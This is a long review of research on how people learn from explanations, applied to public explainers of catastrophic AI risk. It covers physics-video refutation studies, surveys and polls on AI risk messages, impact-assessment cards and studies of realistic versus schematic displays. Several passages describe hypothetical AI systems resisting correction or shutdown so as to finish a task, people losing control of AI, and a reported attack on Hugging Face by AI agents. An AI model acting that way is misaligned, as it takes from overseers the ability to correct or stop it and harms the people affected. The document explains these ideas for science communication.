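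Warning people that ease can mislead them may help a little. In a later physics course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the subject near the start of term, and 75% of students said that it helped them feel more favourable towards active learning. This doesn't show that they judged themselves more accurately, which may be harder to achieve. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (2026) (JOLs are "judgments of learning") tested whether feedback could correct illusions such as expecting to remember words better when they are in large print, and concludes that it could not.

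### How a smooth account leaves a misconception in place

A viewer can follow every sentence of a clear explanation and still keep a wrong idea, if the explanation never mentions that idea. Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008), in *Saying the wrong thing*, tested this with videos about Newton's first two laws of motion. They randomly assigned first-year physics students in Sydney to one of four versions:

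- a concise exposition of the correct physics, seven minutes long;
- the same exposition with interesting extra information, which made it over 11 minutes long;
- a refutation, in which the speaker also stated common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong;
- a dialogue, in which a student voiced the same misconceptions and a tutor helped to correct them.

One common misconception was that a ball thrown into the air keeps an upward force from the hand, which gradually dies away. In fact, once the ball has left the hand, the only forces on it are gravity and a little air resistance. The concise exposition gave the correct account but did not mention the misconception.

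Students answered the same 26 multiple-choice questions before and after watching. Their scores rose by an average of 1.8 marks after the concise exposition, 2.4 after the extended exposition, 4.4 after the refutation and 4.8 after the dialogue. Compared with the concise exposition, the effect sizes were 0.79 for the refutation and 0.83 for the dialogue. Longer viewing time does not explain the larger gains, because the extended exposition was as long as the dialogue and longer than the refutation.

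One caveat is that the researchers excluded 314 of the 678 students who took part, for reasons such as not finishing the test or watching more than one video. They also tested students straight after the video, so they could not tell how long the benefit lasted. The experiment shows that a clear, accurate video can teach very little, but it does not show that students preferred that video, because the researchers measured only learning and left students' opinions to later interviews.

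The belief that a dangerous machine must be conscious or malicious could survive in the same way. Suppose a film's narrator says: "Developers train an AI system to pursue a goal. The goal is not quite the one they intended. As the system becomes more capable, it resists correction, and eventually people lose control of it." This summarizes the argument fairly, but a viewer who already holds that belief can take "pursue a goal" to mean that the machine has desires, and "resists correction" to mean that it resents its makers. The narration feels easy to follow partly because it fits a story the viewer already knows.

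This viewer would probably say they understood the film, but would draw the wrong conclusions from it. They might think that people are safe as long as nobody builds a conscious machine, or that a friendly chatbot cannot have a dangerous goal.

A refutation would mention the vengeful robot to reject it: "You may be picturing a machine that wakes up and turns against us. The argument doesn't depend on that. Suppose someone is about to switch off a system that is working on a task. The system can't finish the task if it is off, so a capable one could try to prevent the shutdown without hating anyone or feeling anything." Viewers then have to choose between two explanations of the same behaviour.

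No published trial appears to have compared two such scripts, so we are inferring from physics teaching that the refutation would teach more. The conclusion about AI risk is also not settled the way Newton's laws are.

Refutations can also backfire. Muller and colleagues discuss some earlier research on written refutations in which students found support for their misconceptions when the text did not reject them directly enough. A film that opens with a minute of menacing robots and then says only "but it may not look like this" could have the same effect. The physics experiment showed no sign that presenting misconceptions harmed the more advanced students, who probably held fewer of them, but many of these students already scored too high to show much change.

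### When preference is the right thing to measure

The students in these experiments had a reason to sit through the material. Harvard's were in class, and Sydney's earned a mark towards an assignment. The public has no such reason, and an explainer that nobody finishes teaches nobody. A rough formula for what an explainer achieves is:

total gain = people reached × share who finish × average gain per finisher

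This invented example compares three films by viewers' gains on the eight-point test from the previous section. The first film tells a gripping story. The second states and corrects misconceptions, and pauses to ask questions. The third uses the second film's script, with a better title, a popular presenter and more attractive pictures.

| Film | People reached | Share who finish | Average gain | Total gain in points | Finishers who can explain the argument |
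|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 1,000,000 | 30% | 0.5 | 150,000 | 2%, or 6,000 people |
| Plain refutation | 100,000 | 50% | 2 | 100,000 | 40%, or 20,000 people |
| Refutation, better presented | 600,000 | 25% | 2 | 300,000 | 40%, or 60,000 people |

The story film adds more to public understanding overall than the plain refutation, although each person who finishes it learns only a quarter as much. The plain refutation would need to reach 150,000 people to match it. A producer who looks only at test scores would still choose the plain refutation.

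Total gain can mislead because it treats half a point for each of four people as equal to two points for one. If the aim is for people to be able to explain the argument, the last column matters more, and the plain refutation does far better there. When a format confuses people, wide reach also makes the total loss larger. If the story film lowered its viewers' scores by an average of 0.1 points, its 300,000 finishers would lose 30,000 points in total.

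Preference data are the right data for the first two factors in the formula. Clicks can show which title attracts people, and viewing records can show where they stop watching. Both are better evidence than asking people what they would watch, because people do not always do what they say. Likewise, a ranking of AI messages by how compelling people say they are is evidence of appeal, not comprehension.

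Producers go wrong when they use people's preferences to choose the clearest version. Researchers who study displays call one form of this mistake naive realism, the misplaced faith that a more realistic display will serve its user better. The mistake does the most harm when the audience has to watch. If 200 officials must sit through one of the first two films, reach and completion are the same for both, so the story film totals 100 points and the plain refutation 400.

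When the audience can leave, a producer can choose the title by clicks and the script by test scores. But the title also affects who watches, and one that promises a thriller will attract people who leave when the questions start. The producer also needs to test the script on people who choose to watch, because the average gain among students who have to watch to the end may not hold for them. People who choose to watch may be more interested or may already know the argument.

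## Tests of AI risk arguments, articles, videos and talks

Since late 2022, at least seven teams have shown people an article, video, short argument or talk about catastrophic AI risk and measured how their opinions or reactions changed, such as how likely they thought a catastrophe was, how worried they felt, or which policies they supported. The results may help someone who wants to change minds, but most of the studies were too small or too loosely controlled to show which message was most persuasive.

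### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, ran the earliest of these studies in December 2022 and published it in 2023. It recruited American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to answer surveys. There were ten surveys of 50 people each, and everyone in a survey read or watched the same news item. Before and after seeing it, people listed events that could cause human extinction within a century, in order of likelihood, and estimated the chance that AI would cause it.

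The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of people moved AI up their list or added it, with results ranging from 26% to 64% across surveys. Videos did 4.8 points better than articles, a difference the Observatory reports as statistically significant (p < 0.01).

The items differed in speaker, outlet, length and content as well as format, so the results don't isolate the effect of video. Readers of the results disagreed about why a CNN clip had done especially well. One credited the reputation of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who appeared in it, and another credited the smooth delivery of the writer James Barrat, but neither explanation has much to do with the video format.

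A follow-up in April 2023, described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, used seven more items and 350 Americans. Two of the items came from Fox News, one an article and the other a video, which at least holds the outlet constant:

| Measure | Fox News article | Fox News video |
|---|---|---|
| People who added AI to their list or moved it up | About 30% | About 30% |
| Rise in average estimated chance of extinction | About 4 points | About 8 points |
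| Rise in concern, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The video did better on one measure, slightly worse on another and about the same on the third. The effects of two Time magazine articles differed more than those of videos and articles had in the first round. One by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the average estimate by 11 points, and one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy raised it by about 4. With only 50 people per item, some of these differences are probably due to chance, but they suggest that the choice of article can matter as much as the choice between article and video.

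The Observatory also found that longer items and those from more trusted outlets tended to do better, with exceptions in both cases. It did not measure how long the changes lasted.

The list of extinction events also serves as a measure of public awareness. Before seeing any material, 6.9% of people mentioned AI in the first round and 12.3% in the second. Existential Risk Observatory's later update, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, gives the result of another round in its title. The Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI, so someone who has seen *Terminator* and expects robots to rise up counts as aware, even though explainers have to correct that misconception.

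### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts tested their ten arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, the largest with 500 participants. Grace describes the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* and calls the work small and scrappy. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the probability again.

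In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%. This result could be noise. If the percentages mean that 100 people went up and 75 went down, arguments with no overall effect would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

In the first poll, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Grace and Young had listed counterarguments under each argument in that poll. When they removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The comparison is between separate small polls, but the first poll's split of 21 to seven is unlikely to be chance.

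The reversal is a problem for anyone who treats a rising estimate as a sign of success. Someone who has read the argument and the main objections to it knows more than someone who has read only the argument. But if their estimate fell after reading both, the Observatory's scoring rule would count the message as having had no effect. One commenter on the polls suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel out the drop and would also teach people more.

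The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who used buttons gave lower initial estimates. Young thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Comparing estimates from different studies therefore requires checking how each team collected them.

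One of the eleven arguments Grace and Young tested claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, though they introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from the bottom at raising their estimates.

This result has several possible explanations. A commenter on AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that the text is a pretty good argument that AI will contribute to music production, and that people may have rated it as an argument for that claim. Some participants may have read carelessly. The ranking may also mean very little, because every argument scored between 2 and 3 on average. If the 500 people were divided evenly among the arguments, about 45 rated each one. With a typical spread of answers, two averages would then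 have to differ by nearly half a point for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and most of the differences in the ranking are smaller than that.

Whichever of these explanations is right, a high "compelling" rating does not show that an argument persuaded people that AI is dangerous, and it is even weaker evidence that they understood the argument. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. A producer who asked a focus group to rate draft explainers this way might choose the equivalent of the music argument.

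The estimates may be more informative, since the music argument did poorly on them, but two real arguments did even worse. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. Participants read that experts put substantial credence, for example 5%, on human extinction, but their own estimates had averaged 24% at the start. Commenters suggested that people lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure, which would mean that they had read the argument and learned from it.

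### A three-minute read and an evening at Harvard

Noah Wilson became interested in the question after trying to convince friends and family. He came to think that sceptics mostly did not disagree with the case for AI risk but had not understood it. His pilot study, from about 2025, did not test that idea. He gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and the rest recruited through Prolific, one of four texts:

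- a summary of experts' concerns;
- an explanation of how AI systems take goals literally and pursue useful sub-goals such as acquiring resources;
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company must hire an adult to run it;
- a story in which people gradually lose control of AI systems that run companies and governments.

People spent about three minutes on average with the material. Afterward, 79% of the 100 people said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risk, including 21% who were much more concerned, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of regulation.

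Wilson did not ask for people's views beforehand, so these figures show self-reported changes of mind. He also had no control text. People who have just read three minutes of warnings can tell which answer would be helpful when asked how the warnings affected them, especially if they are friends of the author.

People were randomly assigned to one of the four texts, so the comparison between texts is the more useful part of the study. The story had the highest average change in concern on Wilson's points scale (1.88) and the explanation of goals had the lowest (1.24), but the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.179). Wilson interprets the effect size of f = 0.228 as a moderate effect of reading on concern. However, f here measures how much the four groups differed from one another, not how much people's concern changed after reading. He would have needed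 more than 50 people per text to detect differences of that size reliably, and he had 25.

The lowest-scoring text explains most directly how a system ends up with a goal nobody intended, and why it might try to avoid being switched off without wanting to live. Even if a larger study confirmed the ranking, this text's readers might have learned the most about the mechanism while worrying the least, which Wilson's two questions would not have shown.

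The Harvard event in March 2026 was much longer, at about an hour. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares was evaluating his own talk.

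About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the middle person moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Fifty-four people stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down.

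Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation. Participants also reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed how much they thought they had known.

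The audience was unusual, since 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If bored or unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early, the answers from the remaining 89 would overstate how persuasive the event was.

People also became more confident in their estimates, especially the 15 relative newcomers, whose confidence rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity. They may be right, but students in the Harvard physics lectures also felt they had learned more even though they had learned less. The newcomers were not tested on the argument, so their confidence could have come from understanding it or just from hearing a fluent speaker.

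### What a control group would change

Most of these studies are open to demand effects, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. The purpose is obvious to a person who estimates the chance of extinction, watches a video about it and then estimates the chance again. Anonymous answers, which the Harvard survey used, reduce the pressure to give the expected answer but do not remove it.

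Another problem is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen or given pulls their next answer towards it. The 5% in the expert-opinion argument may have had this effect. Someone who has just typed 10% may also type it again to seem consistent, which would make a message look weaker than it is. A simple before-and-after study can therefore overstate or understate a message's effect.

A study in which everyone sees the same thing cannot compare formats. Running it once with an article and once with a video helps only if people are randomly assigned to one or the other. Otherwise the two groups may differ in age, politics or prior interest. Even random assignment may not cancel out demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. The purpose of a film with ominous music is more obvious than that of a page of text, so its viewers may report more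 worry for this reason.

An experiment on other policy subjects shows how researchers can deal with some of these problems. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a program that helps people write a story about their own lives under a future policy, for example about waiting 14 months for a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. They randomly assigned 1,007 people to write such a story, read an expert-written story about science funding, or use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

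People who wrote about the waiting list felt 0.80 SD closer to the issue than people who wrote about something unrelated, but only 0.36 SD closer than people who read the story about science funding. Using only the unrelated task for comparison would have made the program's effect look more than twice as large. The program changed attitudes to science funding much less than feelings of closeness, by 0.16 SD compared with the story and by a statistically insignificant 0.10 SD compared with unrelated writing.

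*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (Johanna, posted in about 2024) describes an experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles: one frightening, one hopeful about solutions, and one that moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

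The articles ranked differently depending on the question. All three increased support for regulating AI, and support was highest for the hopeful one, though the three did not differ significantly. Johanna found that people thought the frightening article was less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. A commenter pointed out that some other feature of the writing could explain the differences, because there was only one article for each tone. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

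In the newest study, which had no control group, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Participants recorded their reactions on a dial as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals in the first round but did not convince conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a real event, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and the firm says that catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them.

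Engagious gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the second-round script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants in that round then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Some may have been using the films as shorthand for a machine that people cannot control. Others may have taken the attack as proof that the films were right, and so found the risk more plausible while understanding it less well. Engagious wanted to know which messages worked and did not try to distinguish between the two groups.

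### Tests with supermarket cameras and facial recognition

Research on explaining everyday AI systems has come closer to measuring understanding. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared a card with a longer written report. Both cover an AI system's purpose, data, benefits, risks and safeguards, but the card uses short phrases and grids.

The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 people who check that companies comply with rules, and 105 members of the American public. Each participant read about a system and wrote an email recommending or opposing it, with reasons. They did this twice, once with the card and once with the report. The two systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer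 had used.

| Measure | Public, report | Public, card | Developers, report | Developers, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average email rating (out of 5) | 1.91 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Average time | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 49 | 63 | 59 | 67 |
| Preferred this document | 30% | 70% | 42% | 58% |

The public wrote better emails with the card, by about 0.9 SD, took less time and mostly preferred it. Compliance staff showed the same pattern. But preferences were a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Developers gained more from the card (about 1.3 SD) than the public did, but 42% of them preferred the report. Some participants found the card too simple and suspected that it left something out.

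The email ratings measured how effectively people used the card's information, which is not quite the same as comprehension. They did not test whether people could explain how a facial recognition system fails or spot the same failure elsewhere. A top rating required a clear recommendation, details specific to the system, and varied arguments about topics such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card has a section for each of those topics, so a person could do well by working through its headings. The raters also belonged to the team that designed the card, although they did not know who had used it.

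*Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024), an earlier study from the same laboratory, Nokia Bell Labs, used a similar task but did not report scores for it. The researchers built the Atlas, an interactive map that shows 138 uses of facial recognition as dots. A guided story introduces the uses and sorts them by risk, after which people can explore the map. The researchers assigned 70 people to the Atlas and 70 to a plainer dashboard modelled on an existing database of AI incidents.

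In the Atlas group, 53% said the tool had helped them understand both the risks and the benefits of facial recognition, compared with 32% of the dashboard group. The Atlas also scored higher for ease of use (68 against 50 out of 100) and for looks. Everyone wrote an email to policymakers about which uses to stop or approve, but Bogucka and colleagues give no ratings of the emails, so the study doesn't show which tool taught people more.

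A measure like reading time can easily make a design look better than it is. The researchers took it as a sign of engagement when people spent longer with the Atlas than with the dashboard, and as a sign of efficiency when people spent less time with the card than with the report. Both interpretations are reasonable, but extra time can also mean confusion, and less time can mean skimming. Only a score for what people produced, such as the email ratings in the card study, can help show which explanation is right.

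Neither tool covers catastrophic risk. A car park camera that misreads a number plate is a familiar kind of fault, and people can see why it matters without following four or five uncertain steps. The card's advantage over the report suggests that a short, structured summary might also help people explain loss of control, but that subject is much harder.

### What these studies have not measured

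The studies on catastrophic risk in the table include a small experiment by Field, whose respondents read one of four passages.

| Study | People | Compared with | Outcomes | Scored answers or work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory, December 2022 | 500 | Own earlier answers | Extinction events listed, estimated probability | No |
| Observatory, April 2023 | 350 | Own earlier answers | The same, plus concern | No |
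| AI Impacts, 2024 | About 570 | Other arguments, one of them about music | Estimated probability, "compelling" rating, self-rated understanding | No |
| Johanna, about 2024 | 1,200 | Other articles and a control group | Perceived risk, policy support, plans to learn more | No |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Other passages, one not about existential risk | Agreement with statements of concern | No |
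| Wilson, about 2025 | 100 | Other texts | Self-reported change in concern and policy support | No |
| Harvard event, March 2026 | 89 | Own earlier answers | Estimated probability, confidence, priority | No |
| Engagious, July–August 2026 | Not given | An earlier script | Reactions to messages | No |
| Atlas of AI Risks, 2024 (facial recognition) | 140 | A dashboard | Usability, appearance, self-rated help, time | Emails written, no ratings given |
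| Impact Assessment Card, 2025 (supermarket systems) | 235 | A full report | Email quality, time, usability, preference | Yes |

No published study appears to have scored what people understood after seeing an explainer of catastrophic AI risk, or to have compared schematic and realistic versions of the same explainer. Wilson's explanation of goals and his story of gradual loss of control come closest, but they make different arguments, and he asked only about changes in concern and in support for regulation. A small or unpublished test could exist. Designers have also tried other formats. For example, Bogucka and colleagues mention "AI Failure Cards", which use comic strips to show real failures of AI systems.

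Changes in concern cannot substitute for measures of comprehension, because nobody knows how the two are related in this subject. Field found weak links between AI experts' familiarity with safety concepts and some of their views on risk. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 and found that how much they said they knew about AI did not predict how worried they were about it. Both surveys relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, so the results are weak evidence of what anyone understood.

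The kind of study Grace and Young ran could fill the gap. They asked each participant "Do you understand this argument?" They could also have asked those who read "Competent non-aligned agents" why, according to the argument, AI systems would end up controlling the future, and marked the answers. The people who read about music could have answered the same question as a baseline.

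## Realistic and schematic pictures

The evidence on realistic and schematic pictures comes from studies of subjects other than AI, including warships, weather and the human heart. People in these studies often did worse with the more realistic picture, though many had expected to do better with it. But realism helped with some tasks. The results are also hard to apply to AI, because an AI system's goal, unlike a warship, has no appearance for a picture to copy.

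### Why people trust realistic displays

Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, describe their research for the US Navy on the screens crews use to follow ships and aircraft. These screens can show each aircraft as a small lifelike model in a three-dimensional scene or as a flat, abstract military symbol. Users were enthusiastic about the models and expected to perform better with them. But in tests that included naming, memorising and searching for objects, they identified the symbols more successfully.

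The models failed partly because they were realistic. Many real aircraft look alike, so lifelike models of them do too, whereas military symbols are designed to be easy to tell apart. Three-dimensional views are also ambiguous, because a ship that looks small on the screen might be small or far away. In one example, two model aircraft seem to be on the same course, but one is flying level to the south-east and the other is descending to the east.

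Smallman and St. John trace naive realism, the misplaced faith in realistic displays, to the mistaken beliefs that seeing is easy, accurate and complete.

Seeing feels easy because people are unaware of the work their brains do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, thought vision was so simple that he asked an undergraduate, as a summer project, to program a computer to interpret a scene, but the student failed.

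Vision is also less accurate than it feels, because many different scenes can produce the same flat image and the brain has to choose between them by making assumptions. One assumption is that light comes from above, which is why a shaded bump looks like a hollow when the picture is turned upside down. Another leads people to underestimate how far away things are at the back of a scene. This error appeared in 71% of the line drawings made by a large sample of psychology students. It is too small to notice within arm's reach, so people rarely correct it in everyday life.

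People also see less of what is in front of them than they believe. In a well-known experiment, a researcher stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two men then carried a door between the researcher and the pedestrian, and a different person took the researcher's place behind it. Most of the pedestrians did not notice. Navy users watching a busy screen likewise missed many changes and overestimated their ability to spot them.

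Smallman and St. John tested two tools for this problem. The first, a table that automatically listed the important changes, improved response times by as much as 80%, and users no longer missed any changes. The second let users replay recent events at high speed, which many participants had expected to help. Replay was worse than no tool because users missed new changes while watching old ones.

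The article mostly reviews the two researchers' own studies and gives few figures. They also designed the table of changes themselves. They accept that people can have good reasons for wanting realism. For example, users may worry that a designer has left out something they need, and trainee firefighters have to learn to cope with smoke, heat and noise.

In *Naïve Realism* (2011), Smallman and M. B. Cook tested the theory by asking people to plan a concealed route across realistic terrain. Participants generally expected to need more realism than they did, and a less detailed display made the overall layout easier to see. Feedback on the task corrected their expectations, although people with low spatial ability needed explicit feedback. People who watch a film about AI risk usually get no feedback, so they have no similar chance to find out that the pictures did not help.

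### Weather maps and land maps

*Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays* (Hegarty, Smallman and Stull, 2012) reports three experiments with weather maps. Some of the maps showed information that people did not need for the task. For example, a map for comparing air pressure might also show temperature or terrain.

In the first experiment, the extra information made undergraduates slower and less accurate. When asked which maps would work best, they wrongly favoured complex, realistic-looking ones about one third of the time.

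In the second experiment, the researchers tracked students' eye movements. With complex maps, students looked more often at both the irrelevant and the relevant areas. The extra detail apparently made even the relevant areas harder to read.

The third experiment compared undergraduates with experienced meteorologists. The meteorologists were just as likely to prefer maps with realistic geography, and more likely to add weather variables they did not need, but they too were slower and less accurate with complex maps. Experts can therefore misjudge which display works best even for themselves. AI researchers choosing pictures for newcomers have a harder task, because they also have to guess what someone else will find clear.

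Chong's 2017 conference paper, *Evaluating the Effect of Display Realism on Natural Resource Decision Making*, tested interactive maps with 40 students acting as land managers. Half were graduate students with experience of resource management and mapping software, and half were undergraduates with neither. Each student ranked sites by criteria such as slope, rainfall and vegetation, once with a flat map and once with a three-dimensional map covered in aerial photographs. They didn't need the height of the land or the photographs for the task. Because of software errors, the results cover only 38 of the 40 students.

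| Measure | Flat map | Realistic 3-D map |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 701 seconds | 834 seconds |
| Average accuracy | 92% | 96% |
| People who thought they were more accurate with it | 11 | 16 |

People took about 19% longer with the realistic map. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but many people scored 100%, so the task was too easy to reveal much of a difference. People also had unlimited time and a bonus for correct answers, which gave them a reason to check their work.

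Of the 38 participants, 29 thought they had been faster with the flat map, but only 20 correctly named the map they had been fastest with. Chong's evidence that they misjudged their accuracy is less clear. Chong writes that 13 of the 16 people who thought they did better with the realistic map had actually done better with the flat one, but later describes such people as performing equally well on both. Chong also gives the 16 as 34.2% of participants, but 16 out of 38 is 42%.

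Many of the graduate students turned the realistic map until they were looking straight down, then used it like a flat one. Their times with the two maps did not differ significantly, while the undergraduates, who kept rotating the scene, were slower with the realistic map. Film viewers cannot change the angle, because the director has chosen it.

### Hearts, cells and moving pictures

Experiments on learning are a closer comparison for explainers than experiments on maps, because people can keep looking at a map while they answer questions but have to rely on what they learned after an explainer ends.

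In *Learning from text with diagrams* (2006), Kirsten Butcher had students learn about the heart and circulation from text alone, text with simplified diagrams, or text with more detailed, realistic diagrams. Both kinds of diagram helped students understand how the system works, but students learned facts best with the simplified ones. In a second experiment, which examined how students reasoned as they studied, those with simplified diagrams made the most connections between pieces of information. Readers must also make such connections to follow the argument about loss of control.

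In *The effects of realism in learning with dynamic visualizations* (2009), Katharina Scheiter and colleagues found that students learned more about cell division from schematic animations than from realistic ones. *Realistic details impact learners independently of split-attention effects* lists this among the negative results for realism and notes that researchers often blame such results on distraction. A real dividing cell contains much besides the chromosomes a beginner is trying to follow.

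A third study seems to point the other way. In *Instructional animation versus static pictures* (2007), Tim Höffler and Detlev Leutner combined the results of many experiments and found that people generally learned more from animations than from still pictures. The advantage was larger for highly realistic animations, such as videos. Two years earlier, Smallman and St. John had written that animation did little to help people understand events over time.

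However, Höffler and Leutner compared moving pictures with still ones, while Scheiter and colleagues compared realistic and schematic animations of the same thing. Höffler and Leutner's result therefore does not show that realistic animations teach more than schematic ones. The studies that used video may also have differed from the others in subject or audience. The advantage of animation was especially large for physical skills, where learners have to copy a movement. Someone learning why an AI system might resist shutdown has no movement to copy, unlike someone learning to tie a knot.

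### Seductive details

Realistic pictures often contain interesting details that have nothing to do with the point. Researchers call these "seductive details", whether they appear in pictures, words or sound. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* gives the example of a teacher who, while explaining how lightning forms, mentions a strike that killed 16 people at a church in Rwanda in 2018. The story is memorable but irrelevant to how lightning forms.

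The usual explanation for the harm is that working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about, is small. To follow a causal chain, a student has to keep one step in mind while taking in the next, and thinking about the church leaves less room for that. The student may also waste effort trying to work out how the church fits into the explanation, when it has no part in it.

*Keep it Coherent* (Sundararajan and Adesope, 2020) combined 58 studies with more than 7,500 students and found that students who received seductive details did worse on tests of learning. ACU's *Seductive details*, a summary for teachers, describes the combined effect as small to moderate. In Learning and the Brain's *Seductive details*, Kripa Sundararajan calls it "fairly small" and says teachers should not feel too guilty about the occasional joke.

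The details did more harm when they appeared next to a relevant diagram or when they stayed in view, like a picture or joke left on the screen. They also did more harm on paper than in digital formats, and in social studies and natural sciences than in some other subjects. Most of the lessons lasted six to 12 minutes, about as long as many online videos but far shorter than a documentary.

*Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a newer analysis presented at a conference in April 2026, covers 177 effects from 50 studies. The average effect was g = −0.16, and it was largest for comprehension, followed by recall and transfer. On the invented eight-point test from earlier, which had a standard deviation of two points, this would lower the average score by about a third of a point. A trial would need about 613 people in each group to detect an effect this small reliably,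 so most of the AI studies described earlier would probably have missed it.

An average this small could still include some details that do serious harm. Tislar, Lehman and Steelman (2020), in *The Seductive Detail Effect in Popular Youtube Instructional Videos*, compared a real YouTube lesson containing 36 seductive details with a version without them. People who watched the original were less likely to report ideas that the lesson was meant to teach, and more likely to report ideas that were not in the video. The second result is worrying for explanations of AI risk, because viewers already have plenty of ideas from films, but it comes from a conference poster on a single video.

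Seductive details may do less harm to people who already know the subject, because they can tell what is relevant. Sundararajan (2018) tested this in *Seductive Details* by randomly assigning 169 people to one of four versions of a lesson with increasing amounts of irrelevant material. People who knew more beforehand learned more, however much irrelevant material their version contained. They would probably have done better anyway, so this does not show that their knowledge protected them from the details.

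Pictures that help to explain the content are worth keeping. In *When graphics improve liking but not learning from online lessons*, Sung and Mayer (2012) gave students a short online lesson about distance education. Each student saw a version with pictures that helped to explain the content, interesting but irrelevant pictures, neutral decoration, or no pictures. Students liked the lesson more with any kind of picture than with none, but only the pictures that helped to explain the content improved their test scores. As in the Harvard lectures, satisfaction was a poor guide to learning. But the relevant pictures improved both, so a producer does not always have to choose between them.

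Whether a detail is seductive depends on what the explainer is for. In a film about the Sable story, a long shot of the fictional company's lobby might look convincing but teach viewers nothing, while an equally lifelike shot of an employee giving the system internet access could show a step in the argument. To cut seductive details, a producer therefore first has to decide which steps viewers should be able to explain.

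### When realistic detail helps

The psychologist Alexander Skulmowski has spent several years testing whether realism deserves its bad reputation. This is difficult partly because "realistic" can describe different features of a picture. In computer graphics, it can refer to the model's shape, its surface textures, or the style in which the computer draws the image. A picture of a heart can have an accurate shape and flat colours, or a simplified shape with glistening tissue. So two experiments that both find an effect of "realism" may have changed different features.

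Skulmowski and Rey (2021) suggest that realistic details can act as retrieval cues, which help people recall what they learned. In their research on anatomy, realistic pictures helped mainly when the test pictures were realistic too. A medical student who has learned only from clean diagrams may struggle to recognise organs in an operating theatre, where they are wet, irregular and partly hidden.

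According to *When color coding backfires*, realistic details are worth the mental effort they demand only if learners need to know what those details look like. This rule explains why experiments can produce different results. Realistic pictures are more likely to do well when students are asked to label a photograph than when they are asked which way the blood flows.

The detail that makes a realistic picture harder to process may also show people where to look. Skulmowski calls this "the realism paradox". According to *The realism paradox* (2020), realism can act as signalling, the term for cues that point learners to what matters. For example, an illustrator could draw one valve of a heart in lifelike detail and leave the rest as an outline. In some of Skulmowski's experiments, people remembered the realistic parts better, or remembered more overall, but also reported more mental effort.

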